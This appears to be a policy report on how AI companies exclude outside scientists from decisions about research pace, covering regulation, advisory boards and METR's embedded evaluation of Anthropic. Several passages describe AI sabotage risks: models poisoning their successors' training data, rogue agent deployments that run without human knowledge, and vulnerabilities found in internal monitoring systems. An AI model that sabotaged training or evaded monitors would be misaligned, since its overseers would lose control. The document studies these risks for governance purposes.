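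Secrecy is a good reason to limit publication but a weaker reason to deny outside scientists access. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that US nuclear inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data, and that drug companies give their regulator detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. Those industries also have trade secrets, but their inspectors are public officials with legal duties of confidentiality, whereas a visiting professor would normally be bound only by a contract.

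A company's most valuable secrets can also be the best evidence about pace. A training method that makes models improve twice as fast would be valuable to a rival, but an outsider would also need to know about it to judge how soon the next model will arrive. A person who knew of past reviews told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. Outsiders who can't see the evidence have to rely on the company's word. In September, Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that companies are not fully trustworthy sources on the safety of their own models (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

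### The speed of decisions

Some decisions leave no time to consult an outside adviser. OpenAI gives its teams 30 minutes to establish whether an alarm during training is false, and a scientist who attends a meeting every few months can't help with that. Slower decisions still need a lot of preparation. METR's study of Anthropic took roughly 140 working days of staff time. A professor who gave Anthropic one day a month would need more than eleven years to do the same work.

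Part-time advisers also fall behind. Frazier (2026) notes in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that OpenAI's researchers have models months ahead of the public ones. An academic who knows only the public models may be giving advice about a system the company has already replaced.

A company can reasonably say that waiting for outsiders would itself slow it down. For example, METR's verdict on Anthropic's July models came nearly four months later. A company that built a new generation every six months would have spent most of those six months waiting for the verdict.

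Lack of time is a good reason to keep part-time advisers out of emergencies but not out of planning, because many decisions about pace are not urgent. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks without any emergency, which is long enough for a small panel to read the evidence and comment. A company can also stop first and consult afterwards. OpenAI may need to halt a training run within 30 minutes, but it can take longer to decide when to restart. Outsiders could help decide the conditions for resuming, or agree in advance which test results should stop a run.

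The evidence that speed keeps scientists out is indirect. The timetables make consultation look difficult, but they do not show that a company wanted advice and had no time to get it.

### Directors' legal duties

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty. In a public benefit corporation, they must also balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Shareholders can sometimes sue directors who neglect these duties, but they generally have no such claim against a scientist who gave the board bad advice.

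The law expects directors to exercise their own judgement. A board that promised to follow whatever a panel of scientists decided would be giving that judgement away, and the directors would still be responsible for the result. This makes it hard to give advisers the final word on a training run.

Corporate law allows companies to consult outside scientists. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care, so a director worried about liability has some reason to consult more. Companies can also accept limits on their managers. Anthropic's scaling policy, for instance, already requires the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval for some decisions. Boards leave most decisions about pace to the chief executive, so an adviser could influence those decisions without taking any power from the board.

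Directors' duties therefore help to explain why outsiders have no vote, but hardly explain why they can't give their views. There is little direct evidence that such duties have kept scientists out. White's letter to the House of Commons committee rested entirely on the sensitivity of the information.

### The shortage of independent experts

Anthropic wants its evaluators to know how to test frontier models and how such tests can go wrong. It also wants them to be independent, which includes owning none of its shares. Few people meet both conditions, because most people who understand frontier training learned about it at a company that does it.

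Universities used to train more of these experts and build more of the models. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that academia produced more notable machine learning models than industry until 2014. In 2023, industry produced 51 and academia 15. By the end of 2024, no university could build a frontier AI system, mainly because of the cost. Google spent less than $1,000 in 2017 on its first model of the type that underlies modern chatbots, and almost $200 million in 2023 on computing power for Gemini Ultra.

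Academics also had far fewer chips than AI companies. In 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the best then available. In the same week, Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Academics who had any such chips typically had between one and eight. With eight chips, a researcher can study a small model closely, but can't repeat a large training run to check a company's claims about it.

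Researchers tend to go where they can use more chips. In 2011, new PhDs in AI were equally likely to choose a university or a company, but by 2020 nearly 70 percent went into industry. Companies also pay more. Klyman and colleagues compare an average of $113,000 a year for an American computer science professor with $335,000 for a research scientist at a company such as Meta. These figures are at least two years old, and companies have bought many more chips since. Frazier and a co-author wrote in September 2026 that friends and colleagues had left academic posts at leading universities, including Stanford.

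Experts outside the universities can lose their independence in other ways:

- **Public bodies.** Matt Clifford chairs ARIA, a British agency that funds research with public money. In September, Clifford kept that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. The chair of a parliamentary committee called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the government, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).
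- **International panels.** The United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel after Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that it had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed.
- **Government evaluators.** Staff at a US Commerce Department centre for AI safety received a request to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). They don't depend on an AI company, but this raised concerns about their independence from politicians.

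Even METR had to manage one team member's conflict of interest.

A company could also argue that the science is too immature for outsiders to add much, but its own experts have to rely on the same science. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the state of the science. If nobody can measure a risk well, decisions depend more on judgement, and the judgement of people with no stake in the company becomes more valuable.

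Reviewing research also requires fewer resources than doing it. For example, nostalgebraist needed only public benchmark scores to raise a serious alternative explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. Statisticians and nuclear safety specialists might be useful too, even if they had never trained a large model. Some respected scientists already work with company insiders. Gioino reports that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, wrote a September paper with Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark on how AI could speed up its own development.

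The shortage is therefore probably severe for detailed audits of training runs and much milder for advice on when to slow down. Companies also help cause it by admitting few outsiders, because people learn to examine frontier models by examining them.

### The lack of a legal duty to consult

Laws on frontier AI mostly follow the product safety approach, in which a company develops something, tests it and then sells it. Kwon and Casper examined how four sets of rules, as they stood in January 2026, treat models that a company uses only internally: the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law.

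Suppose a company finishes a model in January, never releases it, and uses it from February to help design a successor. If a law exempts research, the company can say that the model is only doing research. If a law's duties begin at release, they never apply to this model. In either case, the company can give the model more chips and more of the research without telling anyone. The successor may face strict rules when it reaches customers, but by then the first model will already have sped up its development.

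SB 53 closes part of this gap. A company has to publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party. But large developers must also explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review these assessments when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the length of time, or how much the company relies on the results.

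Every quarter, large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. They don't have to include the underlying test data, so officials have no independent way to check the summary. The summary can also become outdated before the next one is due, since at METR's latest estimate of the growth rate, the length of task that the best models can finish grows by a factor of about 1.8 every three months.

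Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then modifies every day in February with more training and new tools. By March, the system may be far more capable. But the company decides what counts as a substantial modification, and it may consider every daily change too small to disclose.

Another possible gap is that SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer, so they may not meet the definition.

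The EU's rules cover internal use more broadly, at least on paper. The table compares the two, using Kwon and Casper's analysis.

| Event | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses a model internally | It reviews its risk assessment if the use is "extensive", and sends a confidential summary each quarter | The use probably brings the model under the Act; regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety process |
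| It modifies the model | It applies its own criteria for a substantial change | It judges whether the change is material |
| A serious incident happens | It reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | It reports the incident even if it never releases the model |
| It releases the model | It publishes a transparency report | It gives regulators a detailed report on the model |

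The AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue this exemption should not cover AI that speeds up the development of commercial models. Companies that have signed the code must also assess serious risks throughout a model's life. But nobody has tested these readings of the Act yet, and the detailed report isn't due until the company puts the model on the market.

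Regulators also may not know what to ask for. The proposed federal law would let officials demand a company's code, training data and model weights. But they would first have to know that a powerful internal system existed, and a company could run one for years without their knowing. New York requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models.

Stix and colleagues were more hopeful about the wording of existing laws. They examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. Regulators and courts might therefore extend some rules to internal use without new legislation.

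Even then, companies would mainly have to assess risks and report them. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but doesn't require it to use any. The EU's code calls for signatories to have independent evaluators test many of their models, unless they search properly and can't find qualified ones. The shortage of experts can therefore also weaken the rule. Neither requires a company to ask an outsider how fast its research should go.

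Lawmakers have some reason to be careful, because the same model may help with an experiment and do essential work for the company on the same day. A rule that covered every experiment would burden harmless research, while a broad exemption for research would be easy to abuse. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on it for important work. Newer bills may narrow some of these gaps.

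### Deliberate exclusion and exclusion by default

The direct evidence of deliberate exclusion is strong but covers only a few cases. Anthropic refused a parliamentary committee in writing, removed most of METR's best evidence, and dropped the planned check of how it divided computing power. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September the company also declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

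That refusal doesn't appear to have ended the relationship. In December, the UK government said that its AI Security Institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and still tested the world's most capable models before deployment. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), which records the government's answer, does not specify which models the institute tested.

Most of these cases involve Anthropic, but that doesn't make it the most secretive company. A company creates a record of what it wouldn't show outsiders only if it lets some in. Google's best-known attempt to bring in outside experts, an advisory council, collapsed soon after it was announced in 2019.

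Exclusion by default leaves much weaker evidence because there is no event to record. Under its policies, OpenAI "may" seek outside advice, and the law doesn't require it to ask about pace. When OpenAI described its partial slowdown in August, it did not say who had ordered the pause. Perhaps nobody thought to consult an outside scientist, or perhaps someone suggested it and the executives said no. Only internal records could show which happened. Default is still the more likely explanation for most decisions, since outsiders are left out unless the company acts to include them.

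Simply requiring companies to consult outside scientists could bring them in where they are left out only by default. It would do less where a company excludes them deliberately, because the company could hold the meeting and withhold the evidence.

### When exclusion may be right

The best argument for excluding outside scientists comes from the case for pacing research. A careful company can slow down more safely if it has a lead. Outsiders who learn its methods make a leak more likely, and a leak could help less careful rivals catch up. Since the outsiders can only advise, the company may be taking this risk for little benefit.

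The argument for keeping outside scientists out because of leaks is strongest when executives don't intend to listen to them, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a leak would save a rival three months, and admitting a small panel raises the chance of a leak by 2 percentage points. The expected loss is about two days of lead. If the panel also has a one-in-ten chance of persuading the company to take six weeks that it badly needs for safety work, the expected gain is about four days of that work. If the chance is only one in fifty, the expected gain is less than a day, and the company does better to keep the panel out.

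Outside criticism sometimes has an effect. After reviewing Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR expected the company to revise the public version, but that revision would not change the pace of research.

The argument also depends on outsiders being a much greater danger than employees. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and any of them could leave for a rival. Five advisers would add very few people to that number, although they might see more than most employees do and might advise a competitor next. Barring them from working for two companies at once is a reasonable precaution.

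Advisers often don't need the most dangerous secrets. They can consider what to do about a doubling of research speed without learning the training method behind it. Their advice would be somewhat less accurate, since METR found the redacted evidence the most informative. A company could limit this loss by showing the methods to two or three advisers and the results to the rest.

Excluding outside scientists is easiest to defend when the subject is exact training methods, unrepaired security weaknesses or emergencies that last minutes. It is much harder to defend for questions such as how long a company should wait before using a new model for AI research, or what share of computing power should go to safety. Anthropic treats information about its computing power as commercially sensitive, but a rival would learn very little about how to train a better model from knowing the share that goes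 to safety.

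## Advisory councils and boards of outside experts

A company can set up a standing board of outside scientists to get regular advice. Technology companies have done this several times, mostly to discuss products and ethics, and none of the boards described here had a say in how fast an AI company does its research. Most could only advise, though advice can still be very influential. Drug companies usually stop a clinical trial when an outside committee recommends it, even when stopping costs them hundreds of millions of dollars. But President Truman overruled his government's leading nuclear scientists on the hydrogen bomb within about three months. The difference lies mainly in the consequences of ignoring the advice.

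### Designing a board

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out five choices a company must make: what the board is responsible for, its legal form, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it has. A bad choice on any of the five can leave the board powerless. Suppose a company with a board of ten outside experts wants its newest model to choose experiments as well as run them, and wants to put ten times as many AI agents on research.

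The board may never be consulted about this expansion if its responsibility is to oversee model releases and research publication, since the expansion involves neither. A board can also advise the company's directors, help with risk assessments, review how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles, or receive whistleblowers' reports. Advising the directors is the most suitable role here because it can cover research priorities, including whether capabilities are advancing faster than safety measures. Receiving whistleblowers' reports would also help, since employees might tell the board about an expansion that managers had not mentioned.

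A board's legal form affects whether it can block a company's decisions. An internal board, made up of employees, finds things out more easily, but managers can disband it and its members have careers to protect. An external board works under a contract, which can make its decisions binding. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust instead gets its power by electing directors. The only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of in 2023 that could bind a company was Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. If the company in the example expanded its automated research despite a binding decision, the worst legal consequence would be liability for breaking the contract. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to refuse to give a board even that much power.

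If the chief executive picks the members and renews their terms, a member who objects to one expansion may be gone before the next. A separate committee could choose the first members and let the board choose their successors, and the charter could forbid removing a member over the substance of a decision. Members also need time. If each of the ten members gave two hours a week, the board would need more than a year to do one study like METR's of Anthropic.

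A board's voting rules could determine whether a company's planned expansion goes ahead. Suppose a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of all ten members, which means seven, and only six attend. The board can't decide anything, so the expansion waits if it needs the board's approval, but goes ahead if the company may proceed unless the board objects. A board that can't call its own meetings has a similar weakness, because the company can expand in January and put the expansion on the agenda for April.

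A company has leverage over a board that depends on it for funding each year. Meta reduced this problem by paying several years' money in advance into a trust that funds its outside board, whose budget is about $20 million a year. Information is harder to secure, because a company may leave out results, send them late or bury them in a long document. To judge the expansion, the board would need to know how much of the research AI already does, how often people catch the agents' mistakes, and how many chips safety work would lose. A short summary from the managers who want to expand would give the board little basis for refusing.

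Boards without legal power can still publish their views or resign. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Axon paused the project at about the same time, so the protest may have had some effect, but the resignations effectively ended the board.

### A board for internal deployment

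Stix and colleagues propose that an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board oversee a company's internal use of new models. A team of employees would test each model and report the results. The board would then decide whether the company could use the model internally and, if so, write the rules on which people and other AI systems could use it, and for what.

The company could appoint independent outside experts to this board. As models became more important to national security, government officials could sit on it instead. The board could audit who has access, ask for regular updates on the model's abilities, require further outside assessments and review usage every day. Experts who met four times a year could not do daily reviews, so the board would need its own staff or automated monitoring it could trust.

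In the example above, such a board could probably stop the company from letting its model choose experiments, because that new use would need permission. The board might have no say over running ten times as many agents on work it had already permitted. Executives would also still control training runs and the general division of chips.

The board would formally have the final say, but the scheme is voluntary. Stix and colleagues warn that an external board can fail because someone else may have the authority to disband or overrule it, and they cite the fate of OpenAI's earlier board. The board would also depend on the company's own team for its main evidence. Government officials would be harder to dismiss than experts appointed by the company, but they would need a legal right to be there, which company policy can't give them.

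### Google's council of 2019

On March 26, 2019, Google announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Kent Walker, Google's chief legal officer, said the council would review the company's projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Google (2019) described the council's purpose more loosely, as providing "a diverse set of perspectives to inform our work".

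The council was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. One member, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, expected to spend the whole first meeting, which would last a day, testing a draft policy on facial recognition that Google had written and chosen for discussion. According to Bryson (2019), in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, that day was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from members, which implies a commitment of no more than about four days a year.

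Google ended its external AI advisory council nine days after announcing it, before the council had ever met. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, had presented the council as an addition to Google's internal procedures. Employees petitioned Google to remove two controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. In a note added to the announcement, Google wrote that the council "can't function as we wanted".

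The council never gave any advice, so the case offers evidence about how to appoint members but not about whether advice works. Google chose the members without checking whether its staff would accept them. A board advising on the pace of research would face the same problem, perhaps more severely, because it would need researchers to speak to it candidly.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

In October 2025, OpenAI set up a council of researchers and clinicians to advise on how its products affect people's mental health. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), OpenAI promises regular meetings but adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." An earlier announcement, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, listed research among the subjects the council would advise on. But its members mostly study psychology, child development and how people use technology,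 so OpenAI did not choose them to judge the speed of AI research.

Some of their advice clearly had an effect. When OpenAI built parental controls, it asked individual members which controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seemed to be in distress. It then adjusted the tone of the messages. The company had asked for help with these questions and had little reason to resist the answers.

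The members met more resistance over "adult mode", a plan to allow erotic chats, which Altman announced within hours of the council's launch. In January 2026, they unanimously objected that the feature could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told them it would go ahead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal.

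In March, OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. The council probably had less influence on that decision than the outcome suggests. Staff had also objected, engineers had struggled to filter out illegal material, and the age checks had misclassified roughly one user in ten. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that investors may have been decisive, because they saw little profit relative to the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The council's unanimous objection may have strengthened the other critics' case after the press reported it.

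### The panel on artificial general intelligence

In 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft gave outside experts a role in deciding whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end if OpenAI achieved AGI, so both companies needed a way to tell whether it had. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts one reported test, which was whether OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors.

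Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October of that year, an independent expert panel would verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. If the panel agreed, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which it would otherwise keep through 2030.

The panel had real but limited power. It could act only after a declaration by OpenAI, and its verdict would not slow or stop any research. Microsoft's announcement did not specify who would appoint the experts or what evidence they would see. The two companies had opposing financial interests in the verdict, which gave them a reason to want a neutral judge.

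The AGI clause has probably gone. In February 2026, the companies said that they had not changed the definition of AGI or the process for determining it. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Willison concluded that this ended the clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. Microsoft's announcement does not mention the panel or the rights to research methods, so part of the old arrangement could survive in the unpublished contract. But the panel had lost its main financial role within six months. The two companies could make that change without anyone else's consent because the public was not a party to the contract.

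### Committees that can halt a clinical trial

Medicine has used outside advisers in this way for decades. Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of doctors and statisticians with no stake in the result. In a blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the drug company don't know who is receiving the drug. At agreed intervals, a separate statistician who does know shows the committee the results for each group, and the committee recommends whether the company should continue, change or stop the trial.

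Before anyone sees results, the company and the committee agree on guidelines for stopping the trial. One reason is that checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the committee treats a difference between the groups as real if chance would produce one that large only 5 percent of the time. The risk of a false alarm is 5 percent if the committee looks once, but about 14 percent if it looks five times as the results accumulate. Committees therefore usually demand much stronger evidence at early looks. Written guidelines also make it harder for a company to change the standard after a disappointing result.

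In December 2006, Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a heart drug it had spent about $800 million on, in about 15,000 patients. The monitoring committee found 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in a comparison group of about the same size. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a gap at least that large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. The committee recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer immediately ended it and abandoned the drug.

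Although the committee could only make a recommendation, Pfizer had little choice but to follow it. Regulators can halt a trial, hospital ethics committees can withdraw their approval, and further deaths would have brought lawsuits. The committee had also seen the results by group before Pfizer did, so the company had no interpretation of its own ready.

An AI company could copy part of this arrangement. It could give a committee confidential figures on its pace every month and agree beforehand which result would lead the committee to recommend a freeze on the number of research agents. They would also have to agree on how to treat uncertainty. For example, METR's interval for Anthropic's acceleration is 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, it would not trigger a freeze if the rule required clear evidence that the pace had doubled, but it would if the rule required a freeze unless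 doubling could be ruled out. Settling this in advance would stop the company from later choosing whichever interpretation suits it.

The comparison with medicine fails in some important ways. A trial has a comparison group, but no identical company is doing Anthropic's research without AI, so estimates of how much AI speeds up the work depend heavily on assumptions. Trial committees can also wait for harm to appear in a few patients and then protect the rest. An AI that escaped human control might cause irreversible harm the first time, so a committee overseeing AI research would have to act on warning signs. The AI company would also normally see the results before the committee did. A drug company that stops a dangerous trial doesn't usually make a rival's drug more dangerous, but an AI company that stops its research may hand the lead to a less careful competitor.

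### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

In the best-known case of a government rejecting its scientists' advice to hold back, the deciding factor was competition with a rival. In 1946, Congress created the General Advisory Committee to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. The president appointed the committee's nine members, who had access to secret weapons research. Several of them, including the chair, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had helped build the first atomic bombs.

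In September 1949, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Some scientists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful. The committee discussed the idea over three days in late October, and all eight members present opposed it. They gave an all-out effort a better than even chance of success within five years, but objected that such a weapon would have no limit to its destructive power and would kill vast numbers of civilians. Two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build the bomb. They thought outsiders could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

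Three of the five commissioners also opposed the programme. Truman then consulted the secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, who as a group recommended going ahead despite the chairman's reservations. When Truman met them on January 31, 1950, he asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb. They said yes, and he announced the same day that work would continue. The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon in 1953.

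The committee had a basis in law, excellent members and access to the evidence. No AI company's advisory board has had all three. But the committee advised an agency that did not make the final decision. In addition, Truman was mainly concerned with what a rival would do, and on that he had military and diplomatic advisers with different views. The committee's report was secret, so its members could not use it to win public support.

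People still dispute whether the committee was right. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. The design the committee had in mind also proved unworkable, and American scientists found a much better one in 1951. Good advisers can be wrong about both the science and the rival, which is a reason to let them revisit their advice as evidence arrives.

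An AI company can ignore advice more easily than the American government of 1950 could in some ways, and less easily in others. Truman answered to voters, while a chief executive answers mainly to directors and investors. Truman also faced one large decision that he could not avoid, whereas a company can expand automated research in many small steps, none of which seems important enough to take to a board. But the company's researchers can speak publicly about some disagreements and can move to a rival, which gives them more leverage than scientists bound by wartime-style secrecy had.

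### What gives advice force

The table compares what the outsiders could see and decide with the cost of ignoring them.

| Body | What it could see | What it could decide | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's council | Material that Google chose to present | Nothing | Public criticism or resignations |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Briefings by the company | Nothing | Bad publicity, if its views became known |
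| AGI panel | Not specified | Whether OpenAI's claim was correct | Probably a contract dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft |
| Trial monitoring committee | Confidential results for each group | Nothing; it recommends | Action by regulators or ethics committees, and lawsuits |
| General Advisory Committee | Secret weapons research | Nothing; it recommended | Little, while its report stayed secret |

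Independent appointment seems to matter less than one might expect, since drug companies usually follow the advice of their monitoring committees even though they often choose and pay the members. The hydrogen bomb decision shows that access to secrets isn't enough to give advisers influence. Monitoring committees have more influence because they agree on standards beforehand and because other institutions can act if the company ignores them.

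An AI company can make its outside advisers harder to ignore, though it can't create a regulator. Anthropic, for example, already waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A board could give an opinion during that time if it had agreed on its measures in advance and received the data automatically. Anthropic could promise to wait longer if the board objected, and to publish the objection and its own reasons if it later went ahead anyway. It could still abandon the promise, but its researchers and investors would know which advice it had rejected.

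## Outside reviewers who work inside the company

An advisory board usually knows only what the company tells it. Since 2025, a few frontier AI companies have let outside evaluators examine documents and, later, unreleased models directly. Since October 2026, evaluators have also worked inside Anthropic. Six METR staff now have access close to an employee's, the most of any of these evaluators, and Anthropic has given up the right to block what they publish. These reviewers have reported on the pace of research, but there is no clear sign so far that they have changed it.

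### The first review of a risk report

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would commit sabotage that contributed to a later catastrophe. It examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR then checked the argument.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave the reviewers the report without redactions, a critique by its own stress-testing team, and data from earlier tests. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions METR expected its judgement to depend on, then followed up in writing and in interviews with key employees. It asked, for instance, how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had made a whistleblowing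 complaint about the report. METR relied on honest answers and did not think its methods would be robust against a company that tried to game the review.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a lot of simple misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would miss.

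Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what it had cut from the report. METR found the cuts small and reasonable, but it wanted readers to know more about how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in capability between Opus 4 and an earlier model. Anthropic then added that it had shown METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute", which is how much computation a fixed set of algorithms would have needed to reach the same performance. Even in this friendly first review, the estimate itself stayed private, although it would have given readers some evidence about the pace of research.

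### Four companies at once

In February 2026, METR began a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. Each also gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and about trends in the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies approved which of their non-public facts could appear in the public report, but none could veto the report itself.

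METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mainly examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing, so it could also cover models the companies never release to the public.

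METR acknowledged the exercise's weaknesses. A company could leave silently and for any reason until it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers can't tell from the report whether another company started and dropped out. Being able to leave also gave the four participants some power over METR, since a company that disliked its private report could threaten to leave without the public knowing. There is no evidence that any of them made such a threat.

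Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information. METR mentioned this only where it judged the removal highly relevant to its conclusions, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Comparisons matter for pacing because a company deciding whether to slow down wants to know how far ahead or behind its rivals are.

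That spring, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at OpenAI in October, in which a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research also found new weaknesses.

### The terms of October 2026

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators a month earlier, and had since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

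Anthropic gave the team's six members company computers, a place to work, and access to its internal tools and systems, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can watch a model during training and see how safeguards work in practice, whereas earlier reviewers mostly received finished documents and answers to questions. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

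A few kinds of information remain closed to the evaluators, such as customer data, communications protected by lawyer-client privilege, and the architecture (internal design) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic reasons that evaluators also work with other companies and could leak something by accident, and that leaking the architecture would be damaging, while knowing it seldom matters for assessing risk. If it does matter, the evaluators can receive it with explicit approval from inside the company.

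METR has to keep the team separate from the rest of its staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. The team works under an enforceable contract. Anthropic also requires evaluators to own no Anthropic shares and not to depend on the company financially or operationally.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this kind of work. Anthropic was talking with METR and other nonprofits about a trial in which the evaluators would fund some of the embedded work themselves. In the long run, Anthropic wants the money to come from the government or from a fund with several contributors, but neither source of funding exists yet.

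Anthropic sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, which differ in what they see and what they may publish.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic considers necessary for a narrow study | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can require the removal of certain kinds of information |
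| 3, currently only METR | Roughly what an employee on the risk team sees | About the same as in tier 2 |

A hypothetical case shows how publication works in the top tier. Suppose METR's team finds that employees skipped a required check before putting a new model to work on research, and that a secret training method explains half of a recent speed-up. METR can publish the first finding without Anthropic's approval. It can publish the second too, but Anthropic may remove the description of the method if it belongs to one of the kinds of information they agreed on in advance. Anthropic decides whether it does, though METR may tell readers if it disagrees. METR may always describe how much access it had.

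Anthropic can probably end the arrangement at any time. It describes the access as voluntary, and 春夏冬 mentions no minimum term and no outside body that would have to approve ending it. METR can leave as well. If Anthropic asked the team to leave after a critical report, the public would presumably notice, so this would hurt the company more than a quiet exit would have in the spring.

### SecureBio, Accenture and the assessors at OpenAI

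Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish. SecureBio, a research organisation that studies biological threats, reviews what Anthropic writes about chemical and biological weapons. For a trial review published in July, it received the unredacted text and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk involving known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk involving new ones. SecureBio is now reviewing the chapter on these weapons in the August Risk Report, after which Anthropic may give it more access.

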